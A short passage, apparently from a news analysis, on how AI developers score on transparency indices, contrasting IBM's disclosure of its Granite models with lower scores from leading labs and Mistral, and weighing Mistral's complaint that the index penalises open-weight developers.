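The scores suggest that competition could also reduce disclosure by encouraging secrecy, as well as haste. Details of data and computing power help rivals copy a model, and IBM has less to lose by sharing them than a company with a leading model. This would explain why the leading labs score only in the thirties and forties here, but not why trailing labs leave out the results of danger tests, which are of little use to a competitor.

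After coming last in the Future of Life Institute's index, Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers can add the safety controls they need. But IBM also publishes Granite's weights, and it disclosed more than any other company in the Stanford index, while Mistral scored 18. Customers can add their own controls more easily if they know what the developer has already tested.
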